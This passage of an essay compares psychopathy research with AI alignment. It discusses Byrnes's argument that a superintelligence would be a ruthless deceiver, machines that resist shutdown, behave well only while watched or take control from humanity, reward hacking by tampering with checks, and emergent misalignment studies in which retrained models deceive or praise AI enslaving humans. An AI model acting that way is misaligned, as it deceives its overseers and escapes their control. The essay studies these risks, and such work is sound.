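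Adult patients' moral judgements do change in some cases. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with damage on both sides of this region, which is necessary for normal social emotions. The patients were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to benefit a greater number, but only in one type of dilemma. As with the psychopathic volunteers who gave similar answers, this may reflect weaker feeling about the harm rather than ignorance of the rule against it.

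Their social knowledge may also be less intact than verbal tests suggest. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than 23 healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal emotional expressions, while 9 patients with damage higher up and further to the side in the frontal lobes were not. A patient might explain on paper why an insult is hurtful but miss the hurt on his wife's face. If so, he behaves badly partly because he doesn't notice, and the gap between what he knows and what he does is smaller than E.V.R.'s test scores imply.

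### The same injury in early childhood

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two people who suffered brain damage before they could have learnt any moral rules. The first, a woman, was 15 months old when a vehicle ran over her. She seemed to recover within days, but by three she hardly responded to punishment. As she grew up, she lied constantly, stole from her family and attacked other people, and she later neglected her baby. The second, a man, had a frontal tumour removed at three months. He threatened people, ran up large debts and stole clumsily. Neither showed guilt or remorse. Both came from stable middle-class homes with well-educated parents, and their brothers and sisters were normal.

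Like E.V.R., they had normal general intelligence, but they failed tests that he could pass. When asked about moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, a stage of moral reasoning typical of ten-year-olds. They thought of few ways to resolve a quarrel and often missed what it was about. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the two had never acquired the social knowledge that patients injured as adults keep.

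Two cases cannot show how often this happens. The group's registry included seven patients whose prefrontal damage occurred before birth or in the first five years of life. Five had broadly the same profile of poor social functioning with normal general abilities. One had both social and wider cognitive problems, and one had no significant impairment of either kind.

*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger comparison. As *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* (Ulu, 2014) describes the design, the study compared 8 people with ventromedial damage acquired by the age of 16 with 9 who had early damage elsewhere in the brain, 6 with ventromedial damage from adulthood and 12 healthy people. Participants said whether they would do various things for their own benefit, such as lying on a tax return or killing an annoying boss. People with early ventromedial damage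 agreed to more of these acts, especially if they were injured before the age of five. Those injured as adults rejected them as healthy people did. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data from prisoners and found that psychopathic prisoners accepted more selfish acts than other prisoners.

This result is narrower than the phrase "arrested moral development" suggests. The questions took the form "Would you do this in order to get that?", so they measured willingness as much as judgement. A man could say yes to killing his boss while knowing that it is wrong. The wording matters because Tassy's students differed in what they said they would do but not in what they called acceptable. The poor reasoning of Anderson's two patients is better evidence that understanding itself fails to mature, but it comes from far fewer people.

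*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review of brain injury, cites studies in which earlier injuries led to milder cognitive problems but worse social and moral reasoning. The worse reasoning is surprising, because a young brain can reorganise and so usually recovers better from damage. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* discusses two possible explanations. One is that other parts of the brain need signals from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to develop normally. The other is that this region helps a child learn which situations upset people and which please them, in which case an adult who loses it can still draw on decades of experience.

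### Whether learning morality requires a moral motive

The adult cases suggest that people can retain moral knowledge after losing the feelings that led them to act on it. They don't show that anyone could acquire that knowledge without those feelings, since E.V.R. had learnt how to behave before his brain was damaged. Suppose the accountant had been honest until a tumour changed her at forty. Her understanding of why fraud is wrong would date from a time when she cared, and a machine that had never cared might have no such understanding.

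Childhood injuries are the natural test of whether moral understanding depends on moral motivation, and at first sight they suggest that it does. Without normal emotional responses to other people, Anderson's patients never learnt to reason about them as adults do. This would count against the idea that an agent could know all about morality despite always having been amoral.

However, the injury impaired more than concern for others. Neither patient learnt from losses in the gambling game, which hurt only the player, and both did badly on a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs in the right order. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the damage may have disrupted the brain's use of reward and punishment, and with it all the knowledge children acquire that way. They thought other brain systems might learn social knowledge if teaching used a different balance of reward and punishment.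 So to understand morality, the two patients may have needed the ability to learn from reward and punishment rather than a moral motive.

Inherited callousness also suggests that people can learn what others condemn without a strong moral motive. Callous children usually have no visible injury and, judging by evidence from prisons, many of them probably do learn this. If a strong motive were necessary, they should be as confused as Anderson's patients. A weak motive might still be necessary, because callous people are not known to lack concern entirely. At most, these three groups show that humans need some emotional or reward-based learning to acquire ordinary moral understanding, that a reduced moral motive is often enough, and that acting well takes more than knowing what to do.

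The childhood cases are also an imperfect model of psychopathy. Daniel Tranel, the 2014 study's senior researcher, said that typical psychopaths do not have this damage and that their brains look entirely normal on a scan (University of Iowa, 2014). Anderson's patients were impulsively aggressive, and their misdeeds and cover stories were very easy to see through, so a skilled manipulator must differ from them in some important way.

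### Deficits or different settings

Injured patients plainly have something wrong with their brains, but it is much less clear that people with inherited callousness do. Two writers on AI safety have disagreed about this. In an online essay about how to avoid building psychopathic AI, the first attributes psychopathy to two deficits. One is a failure to take other people's perspective automatically, which the writer infers from Drayton's dot-counting experiment and links to callousness and manipulation. The other is a failure to learn from punishment, which the writer infers from Blair's task with winning and losing numbers and links to impulsive and criminal behaviour. On this account, a toddler who cannot learn from losing friends keeps hitting other children.

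Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that words such as "deficit" and "impaired" assume that something is broken. He does not enjoy scary films, but it would be odd to call that a deficit. His brain may have the same mechanism as everyone else's, at an unusual setting. Similarly, a psychopath may find only slightly unpleasant what most people find very unpleasant. The toddler who keeps hitting may be perfectly able to learn from punishment but not mind losing friends, so losing them is not a punishment for her.

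Byrnes explains both experiments along these lines. Players in Blair's task may have traded points for the fun of pressing the button. Most people may take others' perspectives automatically because they find it rewarding and so have practised it all their lives. Someone who gets nothing out of it would never form the habit. Byrnes offers this only as a possibility, as part of a broader view that innate rewards underlie people's concern for one another.

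The essay and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. The essay allows that psychopaths may fail to learn from punishment because they feel bad experiences less strongly, which is close to what Byrnes believes. They differ more clearly over upbringing. Byrnes predicts that a psychopath raised entirely by praise and reward, with no need to learn from punishment, would still be a psychopath. He cites twin and adoption studies in which the family environment has little effect on adult behaviour. The 2005 twin study partly supports him, since it found that the shared environment had no detectable influence on antisocial behaviour in callous children. The adoption studies that Takahashi and colleagues describe count somewhat against him, since warm and consistent parents did reduce inherited risk. Testing his prediction would not show whether psychopathy is a matter of deficits or settings, because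 genes could produce either.

"Deficit" can also mean either that a brain fails to do what evolution shaped it to do or that a person fails to achieve what she wants. A parent who feels nothing for her baby has a deficit in the first sense, but she has one in the second sense only if she wants to feel something or if her indifference keeps her from achieving her other aims. Only the second kind of deficit would make an agent less intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

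### How to tell the two readings apart

The learning formula from the experiment on students with psychopathic traits can make the difference precise. To allow for settings, we can multiply each outcome by a sensitivity, which is how much it matters to the person:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (sensitivity × outcome − old expectation)

A deficit in learning would be a low learning rate, and an unusual setting would be a low sensitivity. Suppose that pressing a button always loses the player 10 points. A typical player has a learning rate of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1. A second player has the same learning rate but a sensitivity of 0.2, and a third has normal sensitivity but a learning rate of 0.1. All three start out expecting no loss, and the table shows the loss each comes to expect.

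| Losses so far | Typical player | Low sensitivity | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

The two unusual players are indistinguishable after one loss. After twenty losses, the slow learner has nearly caught up with the typical player, while the insensitive one still treats the loss as trivial and always will. A long enough experiment could tell them apart if people learn roughly as the formula assumes.

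It would also help to ask the players which numbers lose points. A player who can say that a number loses 2,000 points and presses anyway has learnt the fact and does not mind the loss, while one who cannot say which numbers lose has probably failed to learn. Experimenters could also replace points with something each player demonstrably cares about and see whether the errors disappear. In Blair's task, the size of the loss made no difference to psychopaths. Low sensitivity to losses would hardly explain this, because they should still have avoided the largest losses more than the smallest. Their sensitivity would have to be close to zero, or they would have to be ignoring the losses altogether.

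Byrnes also predicts that in some games psychopaths would beat people who are afraid of losing. A setting should help in some circumstances and hurt in others, whereas a real inability should rarely help. Drayton's high scorers had a small advantage of this kind, because the figure's perspective distracted them less when they had to report only their own.

Instructions are informative for the same reason. If telling a person to empathise is enough to make him do it, he had the ability and was not using it. An instruction made the responses of Meffert's offenders almost normal, which favours the settings reading. The responses of Decety's prisoners stayed abnormal, which fits the deficit reading better.

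Following children over time might be the most direct way to test which deficit comes first. On Byrnes's account, callous children start out finding other people less rewarding, and their automatic perspective-taking falls behind later, as other children get more practice. If perspective-taking fails first, it should be weak before the children show any lack of interest in people. The twin studies cannot show which comes first, because they relied on ratings by teachers and mothers and began well after infancy.

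Both readings may be right about different people, or about different parts of psychopathy. Callousness looks more like a setting, because many callous people do well when they have a reason to try. The impulsiveness of some convicted psychopaths looks more like a deficit, because it often defeats their own plans. Byrnes would dispute that impulsiveness is a deficit, since he suspects that psychopaths find ordinary life dull and take risks for stimulation. On his view, the man who robbed a petrol station for beer on his way to a party may have done it mainly for the excitement.

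### What each reading implies for machines

On the deficit reading, a machine without moral motives need not share psychopaths' practical failures, because it need not have the fault that causes them. Critics of the orthogonality thesis then cannot cite psychopaths' bad planning as evidence that an amoral machine would plan badly, and the machine's designers could not rely on recklessness to reveal that it is amoral. Supporters of the thesis could still cite a competent psychopath to show that a person can manage with little moral concern, but psychopaths would be damaged social agents, and so a poor guide to how an undamaged agent with other goals behaves.

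The settings reading makes the human case a closer model for artificial agents. A psychopath's ability to learn would be intact, but he would find different things rewarding, much like a machine trained on an unusual reward function. His habits would be worth studying for what they suggest about such a machine, especially his habit of considering other people's point of view only when it is useful to him.

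Even so, a machine would share a psychopath's failings only if it shared the settings that cause them. Byrnes describes two themes in psychopathy, a weak response to other people and a low level of arousal that leads to thrill-seeking. A machine could have the first without the second. If its reward function gave no weight to anyone's welfare but heavily penalized failed plans, it might be as indifferent as a psychopath but far more careful. The accountant is more like such a machine than like most of the men in the prison studies.

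The two readings also suggest different remedies. The essay recommends building machines that always predict how their actions will affect others, consider those predictions in every decision, and can learn from punishment. If psychopathy is mostly a matter of settings, the prediction matters less than the weight the machine gives it. A machine that always predicted a pensioner's distress might still take his savings if it gave that distress no weight.

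The comparison is limited under either interpretation, because most callous people want money, excitement or admiration, and a machine's rewards need not include anything similar.

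## Evolved social drives and designed reward functions

Even very callous people want recognisably human things. A callous accountant might steal because she wants a bigger house and her colleagues' envy. She gets bored and lonely, and she would hate to go to prison. She relies on employers, doctors and shopkeepers, and she knows she will die. These facts help other people predict what she will do and give them some influence over her.

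Byrnes, who suggested that psychopaths' brains have unusual settings, traces many human wants to separate innate drives. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes different brain circuits for play, love, lust, loneliness, the desire to be feared, and the desire to think about or interact with other people. Someone could therefore have very little compassion but still have all of these drives. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, a reader asked why sociopaths, Byrnes's usual word for psychopaths, so often pursue status if they care little for approval. Byrnes replied that the typical sociopath probably has a very weak wish for admiration, but that dominance-seeking comes mainly from another drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths.

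A machine need not have any of these drives. Crable observes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, whereas AI feels no pain or fear of death. A machine without fear might still resist shutdown, because it could not pursue its goal once it was off. But if a copy could finish the job, the machine would have no such reason to resist, whereas the accountant would gain nothing from a twin who spent the money while she was in prison. Psychopaths seem to differ from other people in a few drives, and a machine could differ in all of them, so the human case may understate how alien an amoral agent could be.

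### Byrnes's theory of social drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. One, the cortex and several other areas, starts out with almost no content and learns from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that genes specify, such as finding pain bad and food good when hungry. These reactions do the same job as an artificial agent's reward function.

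He suggests that a single circuit in the second system produces much of our social motivation. How it responds to another person depends on whether we regard them as a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about us. This gives four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure pleases me and their distress upsets me | Approval Reward: I enjoy their good opinion and dislike their bad one |
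| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their distress pleases me | Provocation Reward: I enjoy picking a fight with them |

Sympathy Reward leads to compassion. Approval Reward leads people to follow norms and, over time, to take pride in doing so.

The theory has to explain why people care about friends who are out of sight. Byrnes compares this to the fear of spiders. Genes can build a detector that makes the sight of a spider unpleasant, but they cannot build one for the knowledge that a spider is somewhere behind you. If only the sight felt bad, closing your eyes would stop the feeling. Byrnes thinks the brain also learns to predict when the innate reaction will occur, and that these predictions can trigger the reaction themselves, so that just thinking about the spider feels bad. In the same way, a person can feel distress at the thought of a friend in a distant hospital, or shame at the thought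 of what an admired teacher would say.

Sympathy Reward does not always make people helpful. If someone's suffering upsets me, I can help them, but I can also look away, decide they are unimportant, or come to see them as an enemy. Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. He attributes this attention partly to Approval Reward, because people like to think of themselves as compassionate. The accountant could read every one of the pensioners' letters comfortably, while an honest colleague might avoid them because they upset him.

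In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), one reader objected that Approval Reward explains why people obey norms but not why they began to punish those who break them. Punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice may start to treat her as an enemy. Once everyone knows that people get angry about things they dislike, anger at a liar becomes a way to show that you value honesty. Byrnes admits he has not worked out the mechanism for the first step.

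The theory is speculative. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the brain cells that would register whether someone is a friend or an enemy, and he relies heavily on everyday experience. However, his argument about machines depends only on the weaker claim that people care about one another partly because evolution gave them rewards for it.

### Whether empathy could arise without a special reward

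Beren Millidge, another writer on AI, disputes even the weaker claim. He argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural consequence of how brains learn to predict reward, so it did not have to evolve for its social benefits. One person's pain has a lot in common with another's, so a brain that has learnt that its own pain is bad may react similarly to someone else's. If Millidge is right, a machine that learns as brains do might acquire some empathy without help from its designers.

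Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, as people do when they like feta and dislike tofu. He also thinks desires disappear if they stop predicting reward. Suppose a child who has only selfish rewards sees a friend get hurt and expects 10 units of pain herself, but feels none. With a learning rate of 0.5, she will expect 5 units the next time and only about 0.3 after five such occasions. Her initial empathy would survive only if something kept rewarding it, such as an innate drive or friends' troubles regularly becoming her own.

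This is a good reason to doubt that empathy would last by default in an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. It is less persuasive for a system that stops learning at release, because the early generalisation might still be in place then.

### Why Byrnes expects a ruthless machine

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that unless someone invents a technique to prevent it, a superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He has in mind "brain-like" AI, which would learn by reinforcement and use a model of the world to plan.

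Byrnes begins by asking how a machine could run innovative companies for years or found new sciences. Random actions would almost never succeed, so the machine would need a way to find the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two ways are realistic. The machine might imitate people who already know what to do, which he believes is mostly how language models work. Or it might want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks imitation cannot take a system far beyond what humans already know, so a superintelligence would need the second method.

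A search of this kind covers any action that would achieve the goal, including ones the designers would hate. A programmer may intend "it's good if the human is happy", but a capable optimiser could satisfy this by forcibly drugging the human. "It's bad to lie" can become "it's bad to get caught lying" if the reward depends on what an observer notices. Humans also plan towards outcomes, but evolution gave them social drives that make some effective actions unattractive. Byrnes concludes that a machine with brain-like learning would be a "ruthless sociopath" unless its programmers found an equivalent to these drives.

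The most convincing part of this argument is that an optimiser gives no weight to anything outside its objective. A chess program, for example, has no mercy, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips. The drugging example also shows that a reward function can refer to human welfare and still produce terrible behaviour, so designers would need to get the social rewards right, which is harder than just including some.

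"Sociopath" is also a slightly misleading word for such a machine. It suggests a taste for danger or dominance, but the machine in Byrnes's argument is only indifferent and pursuing a goal.

One commenter on *6 reasons* expects developers to avoid building ruthless systems, because customers want products they can understand and steer. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to make a program superhuman at Go without making what the commenter calls a "scary maximizer", and that the same may be true of a program that founds companies. Another reader adds that commercial pressure favours systems that don't frighten customers and regulators, and that these may not be the same as safe systems. The first commenter is surely right that customers punish visible failures, but a machine that behaved well only while someone was watching would also escape that punishment.

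### Whether every reward can produce every ability

Dung argues that reinforcement learning can make a system skilled at earning almost any reward, however pointless, which supports part of Byrnes's case. Dung also suggests comparing a machine's final goal with basic human drives. People change their careers and convictions after reflection, but they do not reason themselves out of wanting air or food. A machine might likewise revise its plans constantly without ever questioning its reward.

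Dung acknowledges limits. One is that rewards must not be too rare. If a system earned a point only for curing cancer, it would probably never earn one and so would have nothing to learn from. A more important question, which he leaves open, is whether broad real-world ability requires particular rewards. If it does, this restricts the choice of rewards and, indirectly, the system's goals.

Humans may have evolved social drives because they are imperfect planners, not because there is such a restriction. Byrnes argues in the discussion of *6 reasons* that a perfect planner could do at least as well as one with social drives by pretending to want approval whenever that was useful. But humans, especially when young, often fail to do what would benefit them later, so they are more likely to make allies if they simply enjoy being liked. He compares this to pain. People who cannot feel it are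 often careless with their bodies, even though they know the consequences.

This implies that social drives may make a limited learner more capable, which is close to Railton's view. Byrnes does not think this applies to advanced machines, since they could plan well enough to manage without such drives. But a machine must also start as a poor planner, and it might need extra rewards at first. Those rewards would not have to be moral. Early in training, a designer could reward a system for predicting people accurately or for holding their attention, and it could then learn a great deal from them without caring about their welfare.

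Researchers know little about which rewards produce which abilities. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but training signals remain "deeply underexplored".

### Agents that share each other's distress

Some researchers have tried to build concern for others into artificial agents. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that machines should have something to lose. As Crable describes it, a machine would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance, and bad actions would upset the balance. Damasio thinks an empathic machine must also plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. *Preventing antisocial robots*, a 2023 article in *Science Robotics* by Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, proposed a pathway to artificial empathy.

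In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) cite that article and test two kinds of empathy in simulations. Cognitive empathy lets an agent observe its partner's internal state, and affective empathy makes the partner's state directly affect the agent's own.

The simplest simulation copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and then stays low until the agent eats. If either agent goes hungry for ten steps, the episode ends. The Possessor's reward depends on its drive, *D*, which measures how far its energy has fallen from the ideal level:

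reward = β × (*D* before the step − *D* after the step)

Here β is a constant. For affective empathy, Yoshida and Man redefined the drive to include the Partner:

*D* = *D* of the Possessor + 0.5 × *D* of the Partner

Suppose low energy counts as a drive of 1 and high energy as 0. If only the Partner is hungry, *D* is 0.5, and passing food reduces it to 0, so the Possessor receives a reward of 0.5β. Without the second term, the Possessor receives no reward for passing food.

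Selfish Possessors rarely passed food, and letting them see whether the Partner was hungry made little difference. Possessors with only affective empathy fed the Partner often but indiscriminately, because they couldn't see when it was hungry. Those with both kinds of empathy passed food more selectively, when the Partner needed it. Yoshida and Man found a similar pattern in two more complicated worlds where agents moved around to collect food. In one, an agent fetched food for a partner that had become too weak to move.

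These results support Damasio's second requirement better than his first. The selfish agents could starve, but this vulnerability did not make them help anyone. A machine that feared for itself but did not share others' distress might resemble a frightened psychopath more than a kind person.

However, the result follows almost directly from how Yoshida and Man defined the reward. The Possessor loses as much reward by getting hungry as it regains by eating later, so if we ignore the discount on future rewards, it gains nothing from living longer. If it had earned a point for every step it survived, it would have had a selfish reason to feed the Partner, because the episode ended for both when the Partner starved. The simulation therefore shows that seeing another agent's need does not create a motive to relieve it, but not that selfish agents never have a reason to help.

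Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, take up the same question in a setting where selfish agents can have such a reason. Their agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents predict what their partners will do, and a number λ between 0 and 1 determines how much they care about the partner's result:

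value of an action = (1 − λ) × own expected points + λ × partner's expected points

With λ at 0, agents that learnt to predict their partners still did not cooperate. When both agents had a high enough λ, they cooperated steadily.

The arithmetic for a single round shows why. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 whatever λ is, and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ), so cooperation is better once λ exceeds 0.4. The simulated agents choose partly at random and take earlier rounds into account, so cooperation rises steeply with λ but does not jump at one exact value.

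Concern for others can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the partner always defects. Cooperating is worth 2.5 to the caring agent, because it values the partner's 5 points, while defecting is worth 1, so it keeps cooperating and gets nothing. Albarracin and colleagues found that agents who cared much more than their partners were systematically exploited. In Byrnes's theory, humans have some protection against this because they stop sympathising with people they come to see as enemies. He would leave the two rewards for hostility out of a machine, so its designers would need another way to keep people from taking advantage of it, such as having it refuse to help cheats without enjoying their suffering.

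### Training a model to treat others as itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to change existing language models instead of building concern in from the start. They trained the models to represent themselves and others more similarly, hoping this would make the models less deceptive. They were partly inspired by evidence that people with psychopathic traits show less overlap between the brain's responses to their own pain and to other people's.

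In their main test, the researchers gave the model a scenario in which it wants to steal an expensive object that Bob, a burglar, also wants. Bob asks which room the object is in, and the model counts as deceptive if it sends him to the room with a cheap object instead. For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked the model to recommend a room to itself or to Bob. They then adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two prompts.

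Deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.3 per cent in the smallest of three models, from 100 to 9.4 per cent in the middle one, and from 100 to 2.7 per cent in the largest. Telling the models to be honest had almost no effect. Scores on a general test of ability stayed about the same in the smallest model and fell by around 5 per cent in the others. The models could still say that Bob would think an object was where he had seen it, even when it was actually somewhere else, so they had not simply confused him with themselves.

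The training did not always carry over to new situations. In a story about a treasure hunt, the smallest model still deceived Bob almost every time, but the two larger models stopped completely. All three models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on current ones.

It is also unclear whether the training had anything to do with concern for Bob. A thief who recommends a room to himself will choose the one with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer to Bob. Making the model represent the two prompts more similarly could carry that answer over to Bob without making his interests matter. The accountant might likewise learn to give every client the advice she would follow herself, which would benefit them even if she were still indifferent to them.

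### What might go wrong with copied human drives

Byrnes would give a machine versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, though he isn't confident that this would work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he warns that sympathy alone could be disastrous. A powerful machine motivated only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. In humans, Approval Reward counteracts this tendency by making people proud to respect what others want. A machine would need a balance between the two, and nobody knows what that balance is.

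It would also need to recognise whom to care about. Byrnes thinks that humans have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, which reliably respond to relatives and not to bacteria. People disagree about cases in between, such as insects, and sometimes feel sorry for teddy bears. An artificial agent's sympathy would be useless to us if it didn't extend to humans, and would waste resources if it extended to teddy bears.

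Making a machine want approval causes a different problem. Designers could choose whose approval it wants, but it might learn to seem honest before it learnt to be honest, since both would please the person watching. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a desire unrelated to approval. Someone who loves wine tends to admire wine experts, and may then take pride in becoming someone they would admire. Similarly, a machine that hated confusion might come to admire clear, truthful people and take pride in its own honesty. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way, but concedes that the plan looks convoluted.

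Even a faithful copy of human drives might produce unfamiliar results in a machine. In people, these drives have always operated together with a human body, upbringing and pace of life. A machine would have none of these, and it might also have far more power over others than any person has had.

### A minority among equals

Psychopaths do a great deal of harm, but far less than their indifference would allow. One explanation is that they are a small minority among people of roughly equal ability, who can recognise, avoid and punish them.

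In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Mealey argued that this balance helps explain why psychopathy exists. On her account, cheating benefits the cheat while cheats are rare and others are trusting, but stops doing so as cheats become common and people grow more careful. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

Suppose a cheat gains 10 points from a neighbour who doesn't check up on him and loses 40 if the neighbour does, and that the chance of a check is ten times the share of cheats in the population. When 1 per cent of people cheat, the chance of a check is 10 per cent, and a cheat gains an average of 5 points per encounter. At 2 per cent he breaks even, and at 3 per cent he loses an average of 5. If honest people gain nothing from these encounters, the share of cheats will settle at about 2 per cent.

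Suppose one cheat is so powerful that nobody can punish him, so a check only stops him from gaining anything. With cheats at 2 per cent of the population, he gains an average of 8 points per encounter instead of breaking even. The difference comes entirely from his neighbours' inability to retaliate, since his conscience is the same as the other cheats'.

Byrnes doubts the evolutionary theory. He has seen no good evidence for it, and he thinks people who live and work together for years would learn one another's characters no matter how rare cheats were. Psychopathy is also about as common as schizophrenia or profound autism, and he considers it very unlikely that either of those was useful to hunter-gatherers. He suspects that psychopaths are an accidental extreme of ordinary variation in personality. But the point about power doesn't depend on why psychopathy exists, because psychopaths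 today live among police, auditors and suspicious relatives.

In simulations by Albarracin and colleagues, planning further ahead made agents much more cooperative with a partner who returned cooperation and retaliated against defection, but slightly less cooperative when they expected little reciprocity. Foresight therefore favoured cooperation only when the partner's response made it worthwhile. A machine with nothing to gain or lose from people's responses would lack that reason to cooperate.

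The limited harm that psychopaths do doesn't show that intelligence restrains an amoral agent. They are held back partly by their own impulsiveness, which a careful machine might not share. Byrnes assumes that a superintelligence could take control from humanity if it wanted to. That assumption may be wrong, particularly if many systems of similar ability could watch one another, in which case they might restrain one another much as humans do.

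A loss of balance could also affect machines that did have social drives. Byrnes debates this worry with himself. His pessimistic side notes that when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be able to lie with no chance of detection, and then nothing would stop it. His optimistic side replies that his underlying concern is to see himself as honest, because he worries about getting caught even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. This side adds that people can even try to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, who could never catch them.

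Byrnes tentatively concludes that some moral motives can survive extreme differences in power, but that Approval Reward does not produce them automatically. A machine might learn only to avoid getting caught, and he thinks it would then wait to misbehave until it had a really good plan. While people could still punish it, its behavior might be hard to distinguish from that of a machine that took pride in honesty.

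## What training selects for in language models

Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ from both the psychopath and the machine that learns everything from an arbitrary reward. They have no innate drives that genes could have made unusually weak, and they learn a great deal about human conduct before anyone rewards them for achieving anything. Any consistent tendencies in their behaviour come from several stages of training, which reward different things.

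### What each stage rewards

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge, mostly human-written collection. Most of the people who wrote that text had consciences, so a model that produces likely continuations will usually sound like someone with a conscience. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes accepts that imitation does not make a system ruthless by default, since the humans it imitates are not ruthless.

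But the collection also contains fraudsters' emails, war propaganda and the speeches of fictional villains, and training rewards the model equally for predicting those. It learns to write the accountant's soothing letter to a pensioner as well as the pensioner's worried reply. Pretraining therefore gives the model a great deal of moral understanding and makes decent conduct the usual case, but the model also learns to write as a wicked speaker when the context suggests one.

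Developers then train the model to answer as one character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. They may train it to imitate good examples, or reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. This can add prosocial behaviour by making the decent character the default. It can also teach the model to please its judges, since an answer that only seems honest may be rewarded as much as an honest one.

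In reinforcement learning, a model tries to write working programs, solve mathematical problems or complete long assignments, and an automatic check scores the result. The check rarely measures whether the model deceived or harmed anyone along the way. Suppose a model makes 100 honest attempts at programming tasks, of which 30 pass, and 100 attempts to tamper with the check, of which 90 pass. Training will reinforce tampering three times as often as honest work, although nobody intended it to. If tampering always failed, the same training would discourage it. The damage this stage does to good conduct therefore depends heavily on how many dishonest shortcuts the tasks allow.

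Inherited callousness is present before a child learns anything about morality. In a language model, an understanding of morality comes first, and later training determines how the model uses it. Changing that later training might therefore make a well-behaved model behave badly without reducing its understanding.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found such a change by accident, as they reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it eight open-ended questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The retrained model wrote that AI should enslave humans, offered dangerous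 advice and expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. On a broader set of questions, its rate of misaligned answers was about 6 per cent. The 2026 version of the paper in *Nature* reports rates as high as 50 per cent in some models.

Training on insecure code had no such effect when the user in each example requested it for a good reason, such as a computer security class. So the flaws alone do not explain the change. The model seems to have learnt what sort of assistant would secretly plant them, and then to have behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

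Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They broke the model's internal activity into many features, each responding to a particular kind of text, and looked for the ones that became more active after harmful training. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

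Psychopathy is not known to reverse after a few hundred good examples, as emergent misalignment can. The misaligned answers are also hostile rather than indifferent. An assistant that says it wants humans enslaved resembles a film villain, whereas the accountant bears the pensioners no ill will and would leave them alone if they had no money. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that training can replace one character with another than that it can produce a calm amoral agent.

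Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* that the effect also varies from question to question. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after narrow training from its internal activity on those questions before that training. They also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for a model that learnt the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Both results suggest that narrow training brings out tendencies the model already had from earlier training, though with a different task or method a model might learn the narrow habit without the broad one.

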